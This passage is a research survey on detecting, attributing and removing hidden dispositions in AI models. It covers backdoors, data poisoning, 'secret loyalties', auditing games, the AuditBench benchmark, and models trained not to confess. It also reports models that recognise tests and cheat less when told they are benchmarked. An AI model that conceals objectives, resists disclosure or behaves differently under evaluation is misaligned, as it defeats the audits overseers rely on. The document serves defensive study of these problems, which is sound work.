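# Detecting, attributing and removing hidden behaviours in trained models

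## Hidden dispositions and the three tasks

A hidden disposition is a behavioural tendency that a trained AI model does not show in ordinary use or disclose when asked. A coding model might write sound software for everyone except the contractors of one government. A shopping assistant might compare products fairly unless the customer has a large budget. People who rely on a model may face three tasks. Detection means deciding whether the model has a hidden disposition, attribution means identifying the person, company or state that the disposition favours, and removal means eliminating the disposition while preserving the model's useful abilities.

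### How training puts behaviour into a model

In conventional software, developers write the instructions that determine what a program does, and other developers can read them. Modern AI systems instead learn their behaviour from patterns in data, as Banerjee and Aarne (2026) explain in *AI Integrity*. A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns a text into a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. Pre-training usually begins with random weights. A program feeds the model an enormous body of text, compares each prediction with the fragment that actually comes next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that fragment more probable.

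After a great many such steps, the model writes fluent text. Developers then begin post-training, which uses a smaller, selected set of material. They train the model on sample conversations with good answers, or they have people rate its answers and adjust the weights to make highly rated kinds of answers more likely. Continuing to train an existing model on a smaller dataset is called fine-tuning, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can do it.

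The training arithmetic is the same whether the developers intended a behaviour or someone slipped it in. Suppose a few hundred documents pair an odd phrase with a faulty piece of code. The weight changes that make those documents more predictable also make the model more likely to write the faulty code after the phrase. Planting such material is called data poisoning. Souly and colleagues, whose result Banerjee and Aarne cite, needed just 250 documents to backdoor models of 600 million to 13 billion weights. An outsider can poison pre-training data by publishing text on the open web, but won't know whether it will get through the developers' filters. Poisoning post-training data mostly requires an insider, who can study the filters first.

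Ordinary tests miss a lesson of this kind because testers see only what the model does on the inputs they try. If the cue is a sequence of five words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible cues, and a million random prompts will almost certainly not contain the right one. An attacker can also train the model to behave normally when the cue is absent. Lamerton and Roger (2026) did this in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, where they built models with a hidden loyalty to a politician. They added near-miss conversations in which the model refuses as usual, and they penalised any drift from the original model's output on everyday chats.

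### Backdoors and secret loyalties

The US standards institute NIST (2025) names BadNets (Gu et al., 2017) as the first backdoor poisoning attack. Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some of an image classifier's training pictures and changed their labels to a class of their choice. The classifier learned to link the patch with that class, and afterwards assigned any picture with the patch to it. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, gives a military example in *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders*, in which a classifier distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their fatigues but classifies anyone with a military patch as a civilian.

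A fixed cue like the patch is called a trigger. A backdoor (or "trojan") is a hidden disposition that links a trigger to a behaviour the attacker chose in advance. "Activation condition" is a wider term for whatever must be present in the input or situation for a hidden disposition to show. For example, the condition could be that the user is asking about tax and seems to be a civil servant, which doesn't correspond to any fixed string of words.

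The hidden behaviour can also vary. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes language models trained by the test team for TrojAI, an IARPA programme on finding and removing backdoors. When triggered, the models answered a question correctly and then added an advertisement for an invented product. The trigger was still a fixed word or phrase, but the models wrote advertisements that weren't in their training data, often fitting them to the question.

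The principal of a hidden disposition is the person, company, state or other actor whose interests it serves. A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition that somebody deliberately installed to advance a principal's interests. "Loyalty" here describes a pattern in the model's behaviour and implies no feeling. Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues (2026) use nearly this definition in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*. They distinguish secret loyalties from overt ones, such as a directive in a developer's published specification, which the public and the market can push back on. They also distinguish them from emergent misalignment, which is unplanned bad behaviour that arises in training, because there a defender has no particular beneficiary to look for.

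Lamerton and Roger put the idea statistically. Take a principal $A$ and an activation condition $c$, and compare the model with a baseline, for instance the same model before anyone tampered with it. If $F_A$ stands for "the output favours $A$", their definition comes to

$$P_{\text{model}}(F_A \mid c) > P_{\text{baseline}}(F_A \mid c), \qquad P_{\text{model}}(F_A \mid \text{not } c) \approx P_{\text{baseline}}(F_A \mid \text{not } c).$$

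They also require that the loyalty be installed before deployment, that the model not reveal it, and that it do harm when it activates. The harm requirement seems too strict, because a model that secretly steers buyers towards a good supplier is still not the neutral adviser the buyers think it is. The baseline is a more practical problem, because an outside auditor often lacks one, though a laboratory always has it.

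### How widely a loyalty activates, and how freely the model acts

Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues describe secret loyalties along two dimensions, which Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises. Activation breadth ranges from a narrow, attacker-defined trigger to the model continuously assessing whatever situation it is in. Action-space breadth ranges from one pre-specified action to any action the model selects by its own judgement.

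A coding model with a narrow trigger and a narrow behaviour might insert one particular faulty line whenever a file contains the string "heron-41", and otherwise act normally. At the broad end of both, an office assistant that works for a whole ministry might check every task for a chance to help one deputy minister's career. It might leave a rival's success out of a briefing, then schedule an awkward audit for the week of a promotion. No phrase sets it off, and nobody specified those two actions in advance. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* uses the term "non-password" for a loyalty that a model pursues all the time in this way. Mixed cases are also possible, such as a password that makes a model look for any way to help its principal.

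The second dimension separates a loyalty from a backdoor. Kwon (2026), in *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats*, writes that the attacker specifies the behaviour in a backdoor. With a loyalty, the attacker specifies a goal, and the model works out how to serve it in each situation.

Opinions differ on how hard the broad kind is to install. Kwon expects it to need considerably more poisoned data than a simple backdoor. One reader objected that a large model already knows what the Chinese Communist Party is, what it wants and how a covert sympathiser would act, so training has very little left to teach. Kwon agreed that the model has this knowledge but held that the hard part is instilling a robust disposition to act on it, and called the size of the gap an open empirical question. Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models of the time lacked the situational awareness and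 agency to scheme for an attacker, but expected this to change soon. Experiments so far have mostly tested narrower loyalties, so the current results on "secret loyalties" apply mainly to those.

Breadth can also make a disposition easier or harder to detect. A disposition that is always active gives testers many chances to see it, which is why Banerjee and Aarne consider constant political bias the easiest kind of tampering to find. But a model that chooses when and how to act on its disposition can make each action look reasonable on its own.

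### A running example: Wren and Veltrano

In this invented example, an assistant called Wren helps organisations choose suppliers. Somebody has fine-tuned it to favour Veltrano, a data storage company, over its competitors Dunmere and Caldis when the user is choosing storage for a hospital. For these users, it plays down Veltrano's outages and overstates the competitors' prices. Schools, banks and journalists get a fair comparison. When asked whether it favours any company, Wren answers that it does not.

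Veltrano is the principal, and the hospital purchase is the activation condition. Wren lies somewhere in the middle on the two dimensions, because the attacker set the condition but Wren has to recognise it from context and produce its own wording and emphasis. If Wren had a plain backdoor instead, the phrase "harbour ledger" anywhere in the input would make it print "Veltrano is the safest choice", whoever was asking.

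An investigator with black-box access to Wren can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access also lets the investigator read or change the weights and the activations, which are the numbers the model computes internally while processing an input. One common white-box tool is the probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on those activations.

Too few cases of real tampering are known to test methods on, so researchers build model organisms, which are models deliberately given a known hidden disposition. They also need matched controls, which are comparison models or test cases that differ only in the feature under study. For Wren, a good control is the same hospital request with the names Veltrano and Dunmere swapped and every price and outage figure left in place. A recommendation that follows the name regardless of the figures is a sign of bias.

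### The tasks as problems with a test of success

A detection method takes a model, some level of access to it, and some prior knowledge. It returns yes or no, or a score that a threshold converts to yes or no. Its success is measured by the share of tampered models it catches and by its false-alarm rate, the share of clean models it wrongly flags.

TrojAI scored detectors on thousands of models, roughly half of them with trojans. It first used a measure that heavily penalises confident wrong answers. Teams then spent much of their effort adjusting their stated probabilities, and the programme switched to ROC-AUC, which is the chance that a detector scores a randomly drawn model with a trojan higher than a randomly drawn clean one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

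A detector that ranks models well can still be useless in practice. Suppose one model in a thousand has a hidden disposition, and a detector catches 95 percent of those and flags 5 percent of clean models. Among 10,000 models, it would raise about ten true alarms and 500 false ones. Reese and colleagues describe false positives as a major problem throughout TrojAI, often because a detector had flagged a badly trained network that contained no trojan.

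An auditor's prior knowledge changes the problem so much that the problem statement should specify it, and a detection rate means little without it. Lamerton and Roger distinguish five levels of this knowledge. At the first, the auditor knows only that models can have hidden objectives. At the second, the auditor also knows that these objectives can be secret loyalties. The third level adds the activation condition, and the fourth adds the principal instead. At the fifth, the auditor knows both and only has to confirm the loyalty.

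Attribution takes the same model plus a list of candidate principals, and returns one name or "none of these". A method succeeds if, over many model organisms with different principals, it picks the right name much more often than chance, which is one in $k$ for $k$ equally likely candidates. The sharpest single check is the wrong-principal control, in which Lamerton and Roger run conversations where the activation condition holds but a different candidate would benefit. They define principal selectivity as one minus the rate at which the loyal behaviour appears in these conversations. If Wren promotes Dunmere just as strongly when Dunmere replaces Veltrano, the answer "Veltrano" is wrong, however many biased recommendations an auditor has collected.

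The length of the candidate list also matters. Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, counts about 25 high-priority principals, and 500 to 2,000 more if every insider with access to a frontier lab's training systems is included. Banerjee calls either number tractably small. Listing that many candidates is tractable, but testing them is less so. Kwon points out that checking for loyalty to a single candidate takes a suite of varied scenarios, whereas checking a suspected trigger takes one run of the model. More candidates also mean more false positives. If each innocent candidate has a one percent chance of being wrongly implicated, testing 25 candidates produces a false name in roughly every fourth audit, and testing 2,000 produces about twenty false names per audit.

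Removal takes a model and returns a changed one. TrojAI's score for this, Fidelity, multiplies the relative fall in the attack success rate (ASR), the rate at which the trigger works, by the share of ordinary accuracy that survives:

$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{\text{Accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{Accuracy}_{\text{before}}}$$

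If the trigger worked 90 percent of the time before and 9 percent after, while accuracy fell from 80 to 76 percent, Fidelity is 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86. For language models, the programme used the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, as the accuracy term. A badly damaged model can therefore still get a fairly high Fidelity. A model that fell from 59 percent to pure guessing at 25 percent would score 0.42 as long as its trigger stopped working. The best entry in a leaderboard snapshot from late 2024 scored 0.52.

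Fidelity also has a deeper limit, because the evaluators measure the attack success rate with triggers they planted themselves. Full removal means the disposition is gone under every activation condition. Suppression is a weaker result, in which the disposition no longer shows in tests but can still return. Suppose Wren's developers fine-tune it on fair comparisons for hospitals, and it then passes every hospital test. If a request from a hospice brings the old bias back, the developers have only suppressed the loyalty.

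### Whom it favours and who put it there

Attribution identifies whom a disposition favours, but someone else may have installed it. Veltrano's sales director might have bribed a data contractor. An investor with Veltrano shares might have done it without the company's knowledge, or Dunmere might have done it hoping that an auditor would find the bias and ruin Veltrano. Wren's outputs could be identical in all three cases.

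In July 2025 Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and attributed it to the model's information about its own origin. If that is right, the behaviour had a principal, Musk, but was not a secret loyalty, because nobody installed it.

Finding the installer takes evidence from outside the model's behaviour, such as training data, access logs and payments. NIST describes one such technique, poison forensics, which traces a detected attack back to the malicious training samples. Banerjee thinks it would be very valuable to go further and identify the attacker, because a researcher whom a company catches once will not get a second chance. But Banerjee's list of principals is mostly people and states with the means to tamper with a model. It helps with attribution only if installers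 serve themselves or their employers, and it would not include a framed Veltrano.

### How the tasks depend on one another

If Wren secretly favours Veltrano, then Wren has a hidden disposition. A correct attribution therefore also establishes that there is something to detect, and a reliable attribution method that can return "none of these" also detects loyalties to the candidates on its list. Detection does not imply attribution, since an auditor can be sure that something is wrong with the hospital answers without knowing who benefits. Older research already separated such questions. *The Trojan Detection Challenge*, a competition on backdoors, had separate tracks for detecting them, predicting the label that a backdoor produces and reconstructing its trigger.

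In principle, a developer can assume a model is compromised and try to remove hidden behaviours without first detecting or attributing them. Being sure that the removal worked still requires detection, because the developer has to search the changed model for any hidden behaviours that remain.

One claim worth testing is that the three tasks are distinct and get harder from detection to attribution to removal. A fair test would hold the models, access and prior knowledge fixed. It could not simply compare scores, because a ROC-AUC of 0.9 and a Fidelity of 0.5 have no common unit. Results would support the claim if, on the same model organisms, investigators could tell tampered models from clean ones but identified principals hardly better than chance, and if dispositions returned after removal even when the principal was known. It would count against the claim if routine fine-tuning removed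 a disposition that no detector could find, or if investigators had to know the principal before they could detect the disposition. There is already a hint of the latter, since Lamerton and Roger's black-box auditors detected the loyalty to a politician only once they knew whom it favoured.

The other claim is that success at detection carries over to attribution and removal. The direct test is to give one group of investigators the detector's findings, withhold them from another, and see whether the first group identifies the principal or removes the behaviour more often. The result will depend largely on what the detector provides besides a verdict. Reese and colleagues describe two main families of detection methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model, and a high score gives no clue about Veltrano or hospitals. Trigger inversion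 works backwards to find an input that sets off the behaviour. An investigator can then run that input, observe the behaviour and train against it.

Even that may not be enough for removal, which Reese and colleagues call an unsolved problem even after a trojan has been found. Attempts reduced the threat, but defenders could not be certain that the model was clean. This is evidence against complete transfer, but it comes from models with at most nine billion weights, and most of the language models among them had fixed words or phrases as triggers.

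## Finding hidden behaviour by auditing a model

The simplest way to look for a hidden disposition is to use the model and watch what it does. An alignment audit is an organised way of doing this to find out whether a model has objectives or habits that its developer did not intend. Unlike TrojAI's detectors, which only had to return a score, an auditor has to describe the behaviour and when it occurs, so audits are also a first test of whether noticing something odd leads to knowing what it is.

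### The steps of an audit

Suppose an auditor can chat with Wren and knows only that it might have a hidden disposition. The auditor begins with open-ended probing, sending many kinds of ordinary requests (payroll software for a bakery, storage for a school) and logging anything strange. Most entries won't reveal a hidden disposition. For example, Wren might get the current year wrong or end every answer with a table.

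Then, in a conversation about a hospital's archive, Wren leaves out a Veltrano outage that it mentioned to a school the day before. This first odd result could be chance, because a model's answers vary from run to run. Wren might also give hospitals shorter answers in general, favour the largest supplier, or favour Veltrano in particular.

These hypotheses predict different results, so the auditor can test them. The auditor sends the hospital request fifty times and the same request from a school fifty times, then repeats both with the names Veltrano and Dunmere swapped. If Veltrano's outages are missing from 40 of the 50 hospital answers but only 2 of the 50 school answers, chance is a poor explanation. Brevity is also a poor explanation if the hospital answers still list Dunmere's outages in full. If the model still omits outages for whichever supplier is called Veltrano after the swap,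 supplier size doesn't explain the omissions either.

The auditor's last step is to describe the behaviour in writing: "When the user is choosing storage for a hospital, Wren omits Veltrano's outages in about 80 percent of answers. It rarely does so for schools." A good description lets somebody else predict Wren's answer to a request the auditor never tried. A vague one, such as "Wren is sometimes biased", would give them little help.

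The procedure is most likely to fail near the start, because an auditor who never mentions a hospital sees no odd result to explain. Many auditing techniques are designed to give the auditor a clue without their having to guess the activation condition first.

### A model with a known hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues built a model organism with a hidden objective and gave it to four teams who knew nothing about its training.

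The objective concerns how developers grade models in post-training. People can't rate every answer, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to imitate human ratings, and use its scores instead. A reward model can make systematic mistakes, and the model in training can learn to exploit them. Marks and colleagues invented 52 fictional mistakes of this kind, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and to Python code with unidiomatic variable names, and lower scores to answers that tell people to see a doctor.

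The researchers then generated paper abstracts, company memos, chat logs and similar documents that described these mistakes as real and first catalogued by an Oxford study. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, on the documents, then trained it to exploit 47 of the 52 mistakes.

The model seems to do whatever it has learned that reward models score highly, which Marks and colleagues call reward-model sycophancy. Two tests suggest that this describes the model better than a set of 47 separate habits. First, the model also began to exploit the five reward-model mistakes that the researchers had held out, although nobody had rewarded it for doing so. Second, when a prompt included a news article about a new reward-model bias, such as higher scores for code blocks, the model tended to follow that bias while answering an unrelated question. It did so more often than when the article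 described the preferences of other groups, such as mathematicians or academic reviewers.

The model sometimes admitted to this by default, so the researchers trained it to stop. One of the 52 invented mistakes was that reward models give extremely low scores to answers that acknowledge such flaws. The final phase of training also included prompts designed to make the model reveal its objective, and rewarded it for not revealing it.

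Nobody in particular benefits from this objective, so it isn't a secret loyalty. The game tested whether auditors could explain a set of odd behaviours. To uncover a secret loyalty, they would also have to identify the principal.

### Direct questions, prefills and the user's turn

An auditor can start by asking the model about its behaviour. When Marks and colleagues asked the model about its hidden goal, it answered that it had none. Asking it to rate itself was slightly more informative. On a scale of one to ten, it rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 on average, which is a hint but has many possible explanations.

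Other techniques rely on the fact that a chat model receives the whole conversation as one text, with markers for whose turn it is, and continues that text. In a prefill, the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer and the model continues from there. If those words presuppose a secret, the model is likely to continue with one. One team opened an imaginary hidden scratchpad with the words "As I plan my response, I should remember not to mention". One continuation was about including chocolate subtly, and another was about reward models. The model mentioned reward models or the training method that uses them in 11 percent of the samples, and described specific habits it had learned in 16 percent. Its training against disclosure had included prefills of this kind, so the technique would probably have worked even better on a model with less of that training.

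A prefill strongly leads the model, which may continue the opening with an invented secret. An auditor therefore has to confirm the result some other way.

The auditor can also end the text with the marker that opens the user's turn, so that the model writes what the user says next. Training to conceal an objective normally applies to the assistant's answers, and Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), a plain-language account of the same research, describes this technique as drawing on a different "persona" with the same knowledge. In 900 conversations, the simulated user disclosed something about the reward-model biases 11 times, or 1.2 percent, compared with 0.2 percent for the assistant. At the simulated user's rate, an auditor who reads a few hundred transcripts would probably see at least one disclosure.

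Dropping the chat format altogether worked better. When given the start of a sentence explaining why an assistant puts chocolate in recipes, the model often completed it with the true reason. Across five prompts of this type, 57 of 500 completions (11.4 percent) disclosed key information. An auditor could only write the chocolate prompt after noticing that the model adds chocolate to recipes.

### Four teams and one hidden objective

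The teams first had about a day to look for anything concerning. The organisers would then show them one odd behaviour, the model's habit of ending poems with a stanza about the poem itself, and ask what caused it and what other behaviours had the same cause. To succeed, a team had to attribute the behaviour to reward-model biases and list more than 90 percent of the 52 biases.

Three teams received the model's weights and a large sample of its training data. The sample included 4.5 million sequences of pre-training text, of which about 450 (0.01 percent) were the planted documents. The fourth team, researchers from outside Anthropic, had only black-box access.

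| Team | Access | Route | Hours with someone at work | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | A feature in the activations led to the planted documents | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | Prefills and several features led to the documents | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Prefills produced keywords to search for in the data | 6 | 10 |
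| 4 | Inputs and outputs only | Did not find the objective | 14+ | 70+ |

The features in the table come from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into many separate components. Researchers interpret a feature by reading the training texts that activate it most strongly. A single researcher won the game for Team 1 in 90 minutes. The researcher ran the model on the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and read through almost 200 of the most active features before finding one that responded to the planted documents. The organisers had planned only one team with sparse autoencoders, but they split it in two because this researcher, who worked in New York, finished before most of the Californian teammates were awake.

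Team 2 used a less direct method. They chatted with the model, listed its odd behaviours and found a feature that was active when the model abruptly changed the subject, for example to recommend a film. They then examined similar features, used prefills to find more odd behaviours, and ran the model on a list of everything they had collected. The eighth most active feature on that list pointed to the planted documents.

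Team 3 drew hundreds of samples using its scratchpad prefill and noticed that reward models and an Oxford study kept coming up. It was about to search the training data for those terms when a different search found a planted document. Someone had looked up two made-up names from a training example, and one of them, Carlos Mendoza, also appeared in the planted document. The match was lucky, since it arose because the program that generated the documents overused certain names, but the planned search would have found the planted documents moments later.

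After finding the documents, each team finished easily, because it could either read the biases in the data or ask the model directly about the Oxford study, which would make it output all 52.

Team 4 spent more than 70 researcher-hours but never worked out the cause and identified fewer than 15 percent of the behaviours. It had clues, including the 8.5 for sycophancy. Marks and colleagues are confident that the task was possible without the training data, because Team 3 had learned of the Oxford study from the model's outputs alone. Their impression is that Team 4 had too many hypotheses to search through. For example, it couldn't rule out that the developers had trained each quirk into the model directly. The training data would have been evidence against this, because it contained no demonstrations of some of the quirks.

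Team 3 also missed decisive evidence, although its audit succeeded. When it sampled from the model with an empty prompt, a few of the long outputs briefly mentioned the biases, but nobody on the team noticed.

Team 1's result is weaker evidence for reading activations than its 90-minute time makes it seem. Marks and colleagues later put the same sentence into an ordinary semantic search, which ranks documents by similarity of meaning without using the audited model, and a planted document came up twentieth. Sparse autoencoders did work in some cases where this kind of search failed. When the researchers ran the model on a conversation in which it slipped chocolate into a recipe, features about reward-model bias were active, but a semantic search with such a conversation usually didn't find the planted documents.

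Access to the training data made a clearer difference, but even this conclusion is tentative because there were only four teams, and they differed in size and background. The planted documents also contained an explicit explanation of what caused the behaviour. Real training data may not, in which case access to it would help less than it did here.

### The open replication

Outsiders couldn't experiment on the original model. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt it with the same documents on Llama 3.3 70B, a model with public weights. They released the new model and the data. They replaced reinforcement learning with a simpler method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers. The new model also exploited the held-out biases.

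Their training against disclosure was more effective. In a hundred conversations with an automated interrogator, the finished model almost never disclosed its objective, even when the interrogator could use prefills or had already been given the objective. More surprisingly, the two techniques that avoid the assistant's turn, simulated user turns and plain text completion, also stopped working. Both had often revealed the objective before this training but almost never did afterwards, although the training had not included either format.

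Marks and colleagues had speculated that having the model write the user's turn might keep revealing secrets even as assistants got better at keeping them. The replication is evidence against this, at least when a model is trained heavily to conceal. The original model received only a short phase of this training, for technical reasons, so its disclosure rates are probably higher than they would have been with more.

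One clue that survived inside the model was a sparse autoencoder feature. It was active when the model inserted population figures, recommended films or exploited other biases, and also on the planted documents, even though the autoencoder came from the original Llama and was not trained on them. But the feature was also active on chemistry and technology in general. Sheshadri and colleagues did not run an auditing game, so they don't know whether a team would have recognised what the feature meant.

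### Automated auditors and AuditBench

Human auditors are expensive, and a team can't repeat an auditing exercise once it knows the hidden behaviour. Researchers therefore also build auditing agents, which are language models with tools and instructions for investigating another model. Petri, an open-source agent that Fronsdal and colleagues released in October 2025, starts from short written scenarios called seeds. An auditor model develops each seed into a conversation of several turns with the target, and a judge model scores the transcript for concerning or bizarre behaviour.

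To compare tools for such agents, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built the 56 models in *AuditBench*, four for each of 14 implanted behaviours. Some behaviours show up in almost any conversation, such as flattery, self-promotion or trying to make the user emotionally attached. Others depend on context. One makes the model give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. Another makes it insert encoded messages about AI welfare, but only when a request appears to be for generating training data. The behaviour closest to a secret loyalty is a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests.

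The four versions of each behaviour combine two ways of teaching it with two ways of training the model not to confess, meaning not to describe its own hidden behaviour in any output. Half the models learned the behaviour from 3,000 example conversations that demonstrate it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned it from 40,000 invented documents that describe it. The training against confession came next. The milder method trained the model on cleaned-up answers, and the stronger method, KTO, also penalised the confessing answers.

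Direct questions and prefills revealed little about the finished models. In a blog post on the benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues report that before KTO, the last phase of training, models trained on documents confessed on about 51 percent of test prompts and models trained on conversations on about 9 percent. After KTO, the rates were about 2 and 1 percent.

The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target and set the target's instructions, and in most configurations it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (words or word fragments), it had to list ten predictions, and another model checked whether any of them described the implanted behaviour. The team ran this 16 times for each combination of 56 models and 13 tool configurations, for a total of more than 11,000 audits. The scoring is lenient, because one correct guess among ten counts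 as success even if the agent cannot identify which one is right.

| Extra tool | Share of audits with a correct prediction |
|---|---|
| None, chat only | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user's turn or text completion, used by the agent itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Prefilling, with automatic prompts | 51.6% |
| User's turn, with automatic prompts | 53.2% |
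| Text completion, with automatic prompts | 58.0% |

The three best tools use the same techniques as those in the second row, but a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at once, runs them all on the target and returns the results. This helped with the models that favour Anthropic researchers, whose favouritism chat alone rarely exposed. When the agent had the target write many user turns, the simulated users kept introducing themselves as Anthropic researchers, because such people appeared throughout the training data. This revealed the activation condition needed for the audit procedure at the start of the section. The agent then compared how the model treated staff of different AI companies and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 audits of one version and 14 of 16 of another.

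Petri's low score partly reflects the seeds it was given. Sheshadri and colleagues ran its first version with the 106 standard seeds, which are mostly about opportunities for serious sabotage, and gave the agent the 50 most suspicious transcripts. The transcripts helped the agent identify deference to users who are wrong, a behaviour that emerges over several turns, in 41 of 64 audits instead of 17. On the models that withhold information to protect animals, the agent did worse than with chat alone, succeeding in 37 of 64 audits instead of 60. Seeds about suppliers and hospitals would presumably work better on Wren, but an auditor would have to suspect a problem in those areas already to write them.

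How the developers trained a behaviour mattered about as much as the tool. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 percent of audits of models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, but in only 22.2 percent for models trained with example conversations and KTO. On these hardest models, the agent did worse with nine of the twelve tools than with plain chat, and no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Text completion with automatic prompts reached 86.6 percent on the easiest group, probably in part because those models had learned from ordinary documents and the tool has them generate similar text.

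The lower numbers are more relevant to a deliberately installed disposition, because an attacker can choose the training method and would want the one that is hardest to audit. However, all 56 models are narrow fine-tunes, and other researchers have found that such training leaves fairly readable traces inside a model. A disposition with more diffuse origins could be harder to find than any of the dispositions in these models.

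### From evidence to the right conclusion

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent. They ran each tool on each model and gave the output, along with the true behaviour, to a judge model, which assessed whether the output revealed the behaviour or pointed clearly towards it. Some tools did well on this test but still failed to help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and found three causes.

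The agent often barely used the tool. It never used text completion in two thirds of the audits where it could. When it used prefills, it often started the model's answer with words the model would have produced anyway. The automatic prompts fix many of these failures to search.

Noise was another cause. Steering models towards honesty made them admit to faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated. When the agent had Petri's summaries, it questioned the target about a third as often as it did without them. Half of the agents that read the summaries used those questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, which agents without Petri almost never raised.

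The remaining cause matters most here because the agent had relevant evidence in front of it and still failed to identify the behaviour. One kind of model, when given an impossible problem, writes a program that merely returns the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder produced features about the input and output formats of competitive programming, which is close to the answer, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed it. Another kind of model becomes drastically more cheerful as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described the rising enthusiasm, but the agent interpreted it as sycophancy.

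The judge had a much easier task than the agent, because deciding whether a clue fits a known answer is easier than coming up with the answer. Part of the gap is therefore due to the difference between the two tests. The gap still matters for the claim that success at detection carries over to later tasks. A tool can pass a test of whether it produces relevant evidence while the auditor who relies on it misidentifies the behaviour, and that mistake makes it harder to find out whom the behaviour serves.

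It is unclear how large the gap is today. Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect tool design to matter less as agents improve. A stronger agent would probably use text completion more often and might recognise a test-cheating program. But even a better agent can't interpret evidence that its tools don't produce, and the outputs Team 3 overlooked show that the failure isn't unique to small models.

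### Audits before release

Laboratories now audit their own models before release, and Anthropic has published the most detail about hidden objectives. In its February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic listed alignment audits among its safeguards against dangerous goals. It did not believe that the model had such goals, and rated the overall risk as "very low but not negligible". Later system cards, the reports that accompany new models, compare models on an automated behavioural audit. In July, Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model yet on this audit, and in September it described Claude Mythos 5.1 as a slight regression on overall misaligned behaviour.

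An overall score of this kind covers only the situations the auditors tried, so it gives little evidence about behaviour that appears only under unusual conditions.

How much a clean result should reassure anyone depends on how often the audit would have caught the problem. Let $p$ be the probability of a hidden disposition before the audit, and $s$ the chance that the audit finds one that is there. If innocent models always pass, the probability after a clean result is

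$$\frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s)+(1-p)}.$$

This example starts with a 10 percent probability that the model has a hidden behaviour and takes $s$ from AuditBench, counting an audit that failed to name the behaviour as clean. At the 86.6 percent success rate of the best tool on the easiest models, a clean audit lowers the probability to about 1.5 percent. At the 22.2 percent average for the hardest models, the probability falls only to about 8 percent. Repeating the same audit helps less than running independent ones would, because misses cluster. In one group of models, the chat-only agent found a hidden bias against AI regulation in one of 16 attempts, so a few more clean runs would have been weak evidence that the bias was absent.

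Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses audits and other evidence to argue that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely" to have escaped notice. The alignment assessment by itself supports only "unlikely". The stronger claim also relies on experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately adversarial training, and an analysis of the training process. The report makes a weaker claim about misalignment that appears only in some contexts, which is that the expected harm is low. It lists as a limitation that such misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects. The report separately claims that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, which would include a secret loyalty, is low.

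Newer models are also harder to audit because they often recognise tests. In 43 percent of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic's interpretability tools linked the model's internal recognition of being tested to a concrete choice it made. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, compares this with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of the effect on behaviour. Without one, a reader can't tell whether the audit scores are slightly or very flattering.

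A small experiment suggests the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34 percent of attempts, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 percent of attempts without it and 53 percent with it. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, and cheating on a task isn't a hidden loyalty. But if a model behaves differently whenever it recognises a test, the absence of a test is an activation condition that an ordinary audit can hardly ever meet.

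Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, treats clean evaluations as one part of a larger argument. Its *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer must be able to make: that training did not reward the model for attempting to subvert its developers, that strong tests found no tendency to do so, that the model made no such attempt while the company used it internally, and that monitors would have detected the reasoning behind one. An audit of the finished model mainly supports the claim about tests. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), also from Apollo Research, argues that outside testers need access comparable to an employee's throughout development, because a model can do damage inside a company long before anyone audits the version for release.

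## Detection from activations and weights

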